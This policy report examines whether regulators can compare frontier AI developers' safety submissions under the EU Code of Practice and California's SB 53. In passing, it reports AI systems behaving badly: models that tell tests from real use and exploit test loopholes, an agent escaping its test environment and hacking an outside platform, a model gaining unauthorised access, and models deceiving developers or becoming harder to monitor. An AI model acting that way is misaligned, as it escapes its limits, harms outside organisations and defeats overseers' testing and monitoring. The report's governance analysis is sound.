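# Can regulators compare frontier AI developers' safety submissions?

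## What developers submit and what a comparison would need

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California based its definition on computing power. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

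Most of these companies now have a safety framework, a standing document listing the severe risks the developer tracks and what it will do about them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with one. It found that the frameworks usually include tests of the model, security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a list of possible safeguards, and capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed, such as being able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

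A system card is a developer's public report on a particular model. In it, the developer describes the tests it ran, what it found, and the safeguards it added. The developer also reports whether the model meets the criteria for being dangerous that it committed to in advance in its framework.

Governments rely on these documents partly because only the developer has the model before release and the records of how it was trained and tested. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, lists five companies that have voluntarily agreed to let a US government centre test models before release. California's lawmakers amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require outside evaluators but removed the requirement before the final text, and New York's dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. In July 2026, however, Illinois became the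 first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Across all the state bills, CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

A regulator holding several of these submissions might want to know which model is more capable, which is riskier, and how either is changing. It can learn this only if the developers made compatible choices, but they have made those choices separately from the start.

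### How each company came to set its own thresholds

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate precautions.

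AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) let companies base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The same dangerous model would therefore be over the threshold at a company that measures capabilities, however good its safeguards, but could be under it at a company that measures the risk remaining after safeguards. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but that assessment was left to the companies.

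The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals due for discussion before the French summit. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. The American state laws that followed rely on the companies' thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, and New York's legislators copied the wording. Legislators in both states also declared that "standardized" reporting was necessary, which seems inconsistent with letting each developer choose its own thresholds.

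Bengio and colleagues suggest that the variety in frameworks may show over time which approaches work best. In a young field, a regulator that fixed one threshold early could easily choose a bad one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) worry that when outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company can adopt a looser one and still claim to meet the same commitments as its competitors, who then come under pressure to loosen theirs. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can learn which framework worked best without some common way to compare the results.

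### Who receives what

Developers send their submissions to different places, and in the United States the "submission" for a released model is largely a page on the developer's own website. The New York entries below follow the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists the main recipients in Illinois.

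| Recipient | What developers provide |
|---|---|
| EU: the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI | From signatories of the EU's code of practice: the safety framework, a Model Report on each model or group of related models, and reports of serious incidents |
| California: the public | The safety framework, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model (a system card can serve) |
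| California: Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York | To the public, the same kinds of document as in California; to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the internal-use summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
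| Illinois | To the public, a safety framework and transparency reports; to the state's emergency management agency, the internal-use summaries; to that agency and the Attorney General, incidents within 72 hours |

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Some Illinois duties, including the audit, do not begin until 2028.

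### Four things that have to match

Suppose two developers each report that a new model is below their threshold for some danger. A regulator can compare the two statements only if four features of the submissions match.

A comparison would need developers to define each risk category the same way. In an invented example, Firm A counts only attacks on power grids, water systems and hospitals as "cyber", while Firm B counts any break-in that a model can carry out alone, including theft from online shops. Both report no serious cyber risk, but Firm A never looked at a whole field of crime that Firm B tested for, and a reader couldn't tell this from the shared label. Such a mismatch is plausible. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that existing frameworks differ in their risks, thresholds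 and threat models (concrete accounts of who does the harm and how).

Even within one category, firms can set different thresholds and so report opposite conclusions from the same finding. In another invented case, tests show that a model would help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus but would not help an experienced virologist. Firm A's threshold is help to a graduate, so it reports that the model has reached the threshold. Firm B's threshold is help to an expert, so it reports that the model is below it.

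Developers' thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are set. Anterola and colleagues give a real example from cyber risk, where Google DeepMind bases its threshold on additional expected harm and OpenAI bases its threshold on what the model can do. The same ability can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes predefined thresholds as common to all safety frameworks. This is compatible with Anterola and colleagues' report that METR, an evaluation non-profit, found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve published policies.

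A developer may also classify a model as having "reached" a threshold as a precaution, without confirming that it has. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. This kind of classification reflects the limits of the developer's evidence as much as the model itself. A firm with weaker tests might classify more models this way, or fewer, depending on how it treats doubt.

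A model's score depends on the test, the number of tries it gets, and the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out its full ability. Suppose two firms run the same set of hacking tasks on equally able models, each with a 10% chance of solving any given task on a single try. Firm A allows one try per task and reports a score of 10%. Firm B allows ten tries and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the tries are independent, Firm B will report a score of about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). A regulator who sees only the two scores will conclude that Firm B's model is far more dangerous, but one who also knows the number of tries can roughly adjust for the difference.

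The number of tasks also matters. On a test of 20 tasks, scores of 10% and 25% mean two and five solved tasks, a difference that luck could easily produce. Outsiders often cannot check by rerunning the test because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests.

Testing every model under the same protocol would still leave one source of error. In the next full edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If one model does this more than another, the same test will understate the risks of the two models by different amounts.

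The last condition is the form of the report, meaning its content, its timing and what the developer has redacted. Suppose the invented Firm A publishes on release day and gives a score for the finished model. Firm B tested a version from two months earlier and has removed the score on public safety grounds, leaving only the words "below threshold". The regulator then has a score for Firm A's finished model but only a verdict on an earlier version of Firm B's. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so long as the developer describes and justifies them as far as those same concerns allow. Some redaction is clearly justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen is itself hazardous. But omissions go beyond such cases, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that evaluation reports leave out details,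 which makes them hard to interpret.

### Capability, risk and change over time

How much has to match depends on what the regulator wants to know. To rank two firms' models by capability, it needs scores from the same test under the same conditions, with enough detail to check that the conditions matched. Matching thresholds would be convenient but not essential, because a regulator with good raw scores can ignore both firms' verdicts and set its own threshold.

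Comparing the level of risk between firms takes more. On top of capability, the regulator has to know who can use each model, what stands in the way of misuse, and how much damage a successful misuse would do. Equal capability need not mean equal risk, and a simple model from Anterola and colleagues makes it easy to see why. For each route to harm they multiply three numbers:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

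The harm that AI adds is the result with the model minus the result without it. This difference is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and less than 1 if only approved customers can. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights for download, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

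In a hypothetical example, criminals without AI attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the total harm is $100 million. A new model, open to everyone through its developer's servers, raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%. Total harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. Suppose two firms each have a model with this same ability. Firm A serves only approved customers, which multiplies the added harm by 0.2, to $40 million a year. Firm B publishes the weights, which multiplies it by 3, to $600 million. The two models would score equally on a capability test, but Firm B's poses fifteen times the risk. Firm B's model could still pose the greater risk even if it were considerably less capable than Firm A's.

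Tracking either quantity over time is often no easier, even within one firm that could keep using its own test. Developers replace tests that have become too easy, and they get better at elicitation, so a higher score for this year's model may partly reflect better testing. They also rewrite their frameworks. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its list of categories awaiting a threshold in February 2026, though it kept testing for them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and to justify it. The regulator then knows that the series has a break, but still lacks the missing figures on the other side of it.

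The risk from a model can also change even if the model itself stays the same. A developer may open a restricted model to the public, or attackers may find a way around its safeguards. The baseline for judging risk changes too. The Frontier Model Forum regards safety frameworks as most valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk, rather than just offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. As those tools improve, an old model's marginal risk falls.

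The multiplier is the weak point in any comparison of risk. Anterola and colleagues chose theirs as illustrations and say that their evidence is thinnest on how much release conditions reduce harm. It is also hard to establish how much safeguards reduce harm. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If a developer claims that a very capable model poses low risk because of its safeguards, the claim therefore depends on another measurement, of how well those safeguards work, and the regulator would have to ask how many attempts the developer's testers made.

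## The EU Model Report: fixed headings, developer-chosen content

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" from their general-purpose models. The term covers wide-reaching harm that comes specifically from capabilities as advanced as those of the leading models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies may choose another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but most of the relevant ones have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. A company that has not signed may send the AI Office documents with a different structure.

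Signatories make ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Commitment 7 covers the Model Report. Most of the report's content comes from the first four commitments, under which a company writes a safety framework, identifies the risks from its model, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable.

### How a signatory reaches its verdict

Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks:

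- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

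The company must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and two companies may well list different ones. The shared list of four specified risks prevents the most basic mismatch, in which one company never looks at a danger that its competitor tests for. Borderline cases are still open to argument, for example whether automated theft from online shops counts as a "large-scale sophisticated" attack.

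The company then writes scenarios for how each harm might come about and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. It also estimates each harm's probability and severity. Under Measure 3.4, it can express these estimates as a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, using words, numbers or a mixture.

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define systemic risk tiers, the levels it uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable, for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The code does not supply tiers or define "measurable", so a company could plausibly choose "solves 70% of our hardest hacking exercises" or "breaks into a well-defended company network without human help".

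The company also decides how to use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must explain its method and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later, or attackers get round the safeguards. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

There is a reasonable case for giving developers this much choice. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and want companies to improve on current ones, which fixed tiers might discourage. They also set a minimum standard, since many of the code's measures call for methods that are at least "state of the art". But the code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever the developers of these models accept as best. If developers converge on the same methods, their reports will become easier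 to compare without any new rule, but the minimum standard does little to make them converge.

### The Model Report, measure by measure

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes at a high level the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models on the market. The company also describes how people use the model, which versions it offers, and how it intends the model to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

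Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks of going ahead are acceptable, and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions could be quite useful to a regulator. If a company writes that its case depends on attackers failing to get past a certain filter, the AI Office knows what to check six months later. But the company picks the conditions, and a vague one is hard to check.

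Measure 7.3 requires most of the information a comparison could use. The company must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks. For each test, it must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's full ability. It must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place. In principle, this lets the AI Office see how much of a low risk estimate comes from a weak model and how much from strong safeguards.

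The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they give little evidence of how often a model does something rare. If a model does something alarming in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples will include it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 that chance falls to about 0.5%. The company must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

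The rest of Measure 7.3 covers safeguards and their limitations, security against theft of the model, and the company's plans for the next six months. The company must describe in general terms how its future models may differ from its current ones.

Measure 7.4 covers external reports. Signatories must normally let qualified outsiders test the model, and they attach or link to any available report from those testers as far as confidentiality allows. A company can skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. If one outside group tested several companies' models in the same way, its reports would be the closest thing in the submissions to a direct comparison. However, each company chooses its own testers and has to explain only why they are qualified.

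Measure 7.5 covers changes that matter beyond one model. Examples include a new way of improving capabilities, or a model that is harder to monitor because its written reasoning has become harder for people to read. A regulator following the whole field would want this information, but the measure does not require any specific measurements.

Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report when it has reason to think that its justification has been seriously weakened, for instance because the model gained new tools, a serious incident occurred, or researchers found much better ways of testing. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. Each update includes a version number and a log of what changed and why.

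Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version without delay. The interim version needs to explain only why the company is proceeding and how the wider risk landscape has changed, so the AI Office may not have the test results on release day. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

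### Two compliant reports that nobody can rank

Suppose Firm A and Firm B both sign the code and each reports on cyber offence. The entries below are invented, but each uses a format the code allows.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Next tier, not yet reached | Model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help | Model solves at least 70% of the firm's 40 hardest hacking exercises |
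| Test result | No success in 12 attempts on a practice network | 22 of 40 exercises solved (55%) |
| Risk estimate | "Moderate" | 1–3% chance of EUR 0.5–2 billion in damage |
| Forecast for the next tier | In 9 to 18 months | 50% chance within a year |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A regulator can convert Firm B's estimate into an expected loss of between EUR 5 million (1% of EUR 0.5 billion) and EUR 60 million (3% of EUR 2 billion). Firm A's "moderate", which the code lists as an example of an acceptable format, cannot be converted this way. If Firm A's staff would use the word for any expected loss between EUR 1 million and EUR 100 million, its model could pose anything from a sixtieth of Firm B's risk to twenty times as much.

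Firm A must justify its criteria in its framework, so the AI Office may find a definition of "moderate" there. But Firm A can also write that definition in words, such as "unlikely but serious".

A numerical estimate from Firm A might not show which firm poses the greater risk. Suppose Firm A estimates a 5–10% chance of EUR 50–200 million in damage. Its expected loss would be EUR 2.5–20 million, which overlaps with Firm B's range. A regulator that cares mainly about catastrophes might still worry more about Firm B, whose worst case is ten times as large.

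Measure 3.4 also doesn't fix the period that an estimate covers. If Firm B's 1–3% is annual and Firm A's percentage covers a model's three-year commercial life, the AI Office has to divide Firm A's figure by roughly three before comparing the two. The same problem arises if one firm counts a single attack and the other counts all attacks together.

The test results do not settle the matter either, because nobody knows how Firm B's model would do on Firm A's practice network. Firm A's result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that succeeds in 22% of attempts would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

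Real reports seem to have the same problem. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI on another of the four specified risks, found that companies' evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also found that existing requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks.

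### What the AI Office can still use

The most useful part of the file is probably the detail on testing, which lets the AI Office discount a score that came from an easy test or many tries. The code also sets a minimum for elicitation. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the company's own scenarios, and they must give the model tools like those it will have in normal use. This should stop a company from getting a low score through weak testing. It does less to make results comparable between companies whose scenarios assume different attackers, such as a lone amateur and a well-funded gang.

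Companies must also say how their scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. They do not have to compare their scores with those of competitors' models.

Human baselines could make results from different tests partly comparable. If Firm A's model did about as well as a professional security tester on its test, and Firm B's model did about as well as a student on another, the AI Office would have some reason to think Firm A's model is more capable. This works only if both firms recruit similar people and give them similar time and tools, but the code leaves those choices to the firms.

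The code does mention competitors' models elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues suggest market analyses of other models' capabilities as one source of background information. A company can also be exempt from the code's security duties for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, but it must compare the two to claim this exemption. Neither provision gives the AI Office a regular ranking of the leading models.

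The code is better suited to tracking one company over time. In its safety framework, each company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to state its assumptions. Suppose a company forecasts in January that it will pass its next cyber tier in 18 months, and in July that it will do so in six. The AI Office can then ask why the expected date is half a year earlier.

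These forecasts are hard to compare across firms. In the table above, Firm A and Firm B both expect to reach their next tier in about a year, but their tiers differ, so they are forecasting different events. The code lets companies use forecasts they produce together, which could bring their assumptions closer but would not make their tiers the same.

A company that redefines its tiers must log and explain the change, and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the new version. The AI Office could then ask the company to score its new model against the old tier as well.

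### Joint reports and "similarly safe" models

A company may cover several models in one Model Report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. For example, it might test a large model thoroughly and argue that two smaller models derived from it are no more capable. This is often sensible, but it can leave the AI Office without detailed scores for the smaller models to compare with those of a competitor's small model.

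The code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. To use this rule for a given risk, the company must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests).
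- It knows of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

A model that qualifies needs no outside testing for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, it needs no six-monthly update either.

This is the only part of the code that calls for something like a ranking, with two models run on the same benchmarks. Both models will usually come from the same company, because the company must know the reference model's design and safeguards well and rarely knows a competitor's model that well. The AI Office could therefore learn that Firm A's and Firm B's new models are each no worse than their predecessors without learning which firm's models are more dangerous.

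The rule may also make gradual change harder to see. A company can disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and a model that qualifies can later become a reference model itself once it has gone through a full assessment. If a company follows a reference model with four more models, each scoring two points higher than the last on some benchmark, and treats every increase as minor, the fourth will score eight points above the original. The company would have to stop doing so if it had reasonable grounds to think that the risk had grown, but the code sets no limit on the total increase. The company could even have released the original reference model before the code existed, so the AI Office may never have received a Model Report on it.

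Outside researchers get much less information. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries need only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model. An academic comparing two companies might therefore find "moderate" on one website and "acceptable" on the other, while the AI Office has the test details.

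### The first formal questions

If a report is too vague, the AI Office can ask for more. *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it talks with a company about its practices and tries to improve them.

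Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. He says companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story carried by The Star, gives the same number and says the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with EU technology commissioner Henna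 Virkkunen, gives the figure of 30 for separate requests about copyright. The most likely reading is that a smaller group received the safety questions.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She also said the Commission did not send the request to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

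So the recipients did not all get the same questions, and some developers got none. That may be a sensible way to fill gaps in what the AI Office knows, but it is a poor way to compare developers, because the office may have to compare one company's formal answer with notes from another company's meetings. The subjects Virkkunen listed also concern safeguards and procedures, so good answers would help the AI Office judge how far a company reduces the risk from its model, but would not show which model is more capable.

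In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests arose from incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen described these requests in much the same terms as those of August, so they may be the same ones.

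Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The answer affects what a regulator can compare, because a signatory owes a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, and its most capable model may still be in testing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If both companies counted incidents in the same way, their answers could be compared more easily than most of a Model Report. But a company that looks harder for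 incidents will probably find more of them, so the company reporting more incidents would not necessarily be the riskier one.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about test results. The AI Office could use its power to evaluate models for this purpose. If it ran the same test on several companies' models under the same conditions, it would depend much less on whether the companies' reports are comparable.

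### Templates and official guidance

An easier step would be a common template for the reports. The Commission has already produced one for the public summary of a model's training data, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was also seeking comments on a draft template for assessing how certain high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights. Organisations that must carry out this assessment will have to use the final version.

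The code contains no form for the Model Report, only the list of contents in Commitment 7. It is unclear whether the AI Office has separately given signatories a template or guidance, perhaps in its dialogues with them. METR, the evaluation non-profit, has drafted an unofficial fill-in framework for the code.

Official guidance exists on neighbouring parts of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 and includes a detailed checklist. That commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The AI Office has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Shared standards for testers could make their results more consistent, though two well-qualified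 teams can still run different tests.

A template that set only the order of the headings would save the AI Office some reading time, but Firm A could still answer "moderate". To rank the two invented firms, the AI Office would need them to estimate the same harm over the same period and in the same unit, and preferably to run at least one test in common.

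## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires much less detail than the EU code, and developers publish most of what it requires on their own websites. California's officials therefore usually see no more about a released model than the public does.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The main duties in SB 53 rest on its definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the act, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will "materially contribute" to large-scale harm "arising from a single incident". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

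- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

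These categories overlap with three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess, but none corresponds to the fourth, harmful manipulation. California's cyber category is also narrower than the EU's. If a gang used a model to plan and run a billion-dollar attack, the gang would be supervising the model, so the attack would arguably fall outside California's definition. The EU's category covers models that enable such attacks. A developer could therefore correctly report a serious cyber risk to the EU and none to California.

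The single-incident rule excludes harm spread across many smaller incidents. If a model ran 10,000 separate frauds on its own, each costing $200,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

### What a developer has to publish

A large developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
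- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- choosing safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
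- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow these procedures
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year, but the law does not specify an approach to any of these subjects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could presumably comply by writing that it rarely uses third parties.

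Each transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Little of this information helps in judging how dangerous the model is. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their framework.

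Only developers above a revenue threshold must publish risk assessments. A company that earned $400 million the previous year would not have to publish one, even if it had raised $10 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models.

Developers also decide when a modified model needs a new report. Each developer must explain in its framework how it judges whether a modification is substantial enough to require one, but two developers can judge this differently. If both improve a model by the same amount, one might publish new results while the other leaves last year's report in place. A reader comparing their reports over time would then see progress at only one company.

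A developer that redacts part of a published document, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, must keep the redacted information for five years. Those records would help the Attorney General in a lawsuit, but the act doesn't require developers to routinely give the unredacted documents to any agency.

### What the state receives in confidence

Like the EU's Model Report, a transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model. Before release, California relies on the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). These summaries must cover "any assessment" of such risk that the developer has made. They are normally due every three months, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule.

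These summaries could be the state's best source on unreleased models, since every large developer would send them to OES. But developers would still use different thresholds and report on different dates. If Firm A reports every three months and Firm B every six, OES might have to compare Firm A's newest model with one that Firm B assessed five months earlier. Nobody outside government can help compare them, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and OES must restrict them to staff who need to see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

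OES also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which the act defines narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

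A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone will therefore often fall outside the list. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had responded to opponents' objections by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

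From January 2027, OES will publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will give only anonymised, combined figures. If it gives a total of five incidents, readers will not know whether five companies had one each or one company had all five.

### Why the documents come out so different

The state enforces each developer's own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and may seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. If Firm A promises to run ten tests on every model and runs nine, while Firm B promises two and runs both, only Firm A has broken the law, even though the public knows far more about Firm A's model.

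This gives companies a reason to promise less, though perhaps a weak one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and bad publicity may worry such a company more. The Assembly committee lists lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

Developers can use a system card as their transparency report, which saves them from writing the same thing twice. The legally required summaries can therefore appear anywhere in a long document that the company designed for other readers. The law sets no order, headings or units for them.

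No California agency has clear authority to prescribe a format for the frameworks or transparency reports. OES must set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which gives it some influence over their format. The act expressly allows OES to write regulations only on which federal rules can stand in for California's incident reporting. Every year the Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating, but it can only make recommendations to the Legislature. Cities and counties cannot set a format either, because the act overrides local rules on the subject.

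The Attorney General could argue in court that a very thin framework is not a "compliant document", and a judge might then have to decide how much detail is enough. A national or international standards body could also publish a common reporting format. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so each would have to explain its approach to the format, though it could say that it had chosen a different one.

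### Anthropic's two sets of commitments

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company has had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. It kept that as a voluntary policy and wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements.

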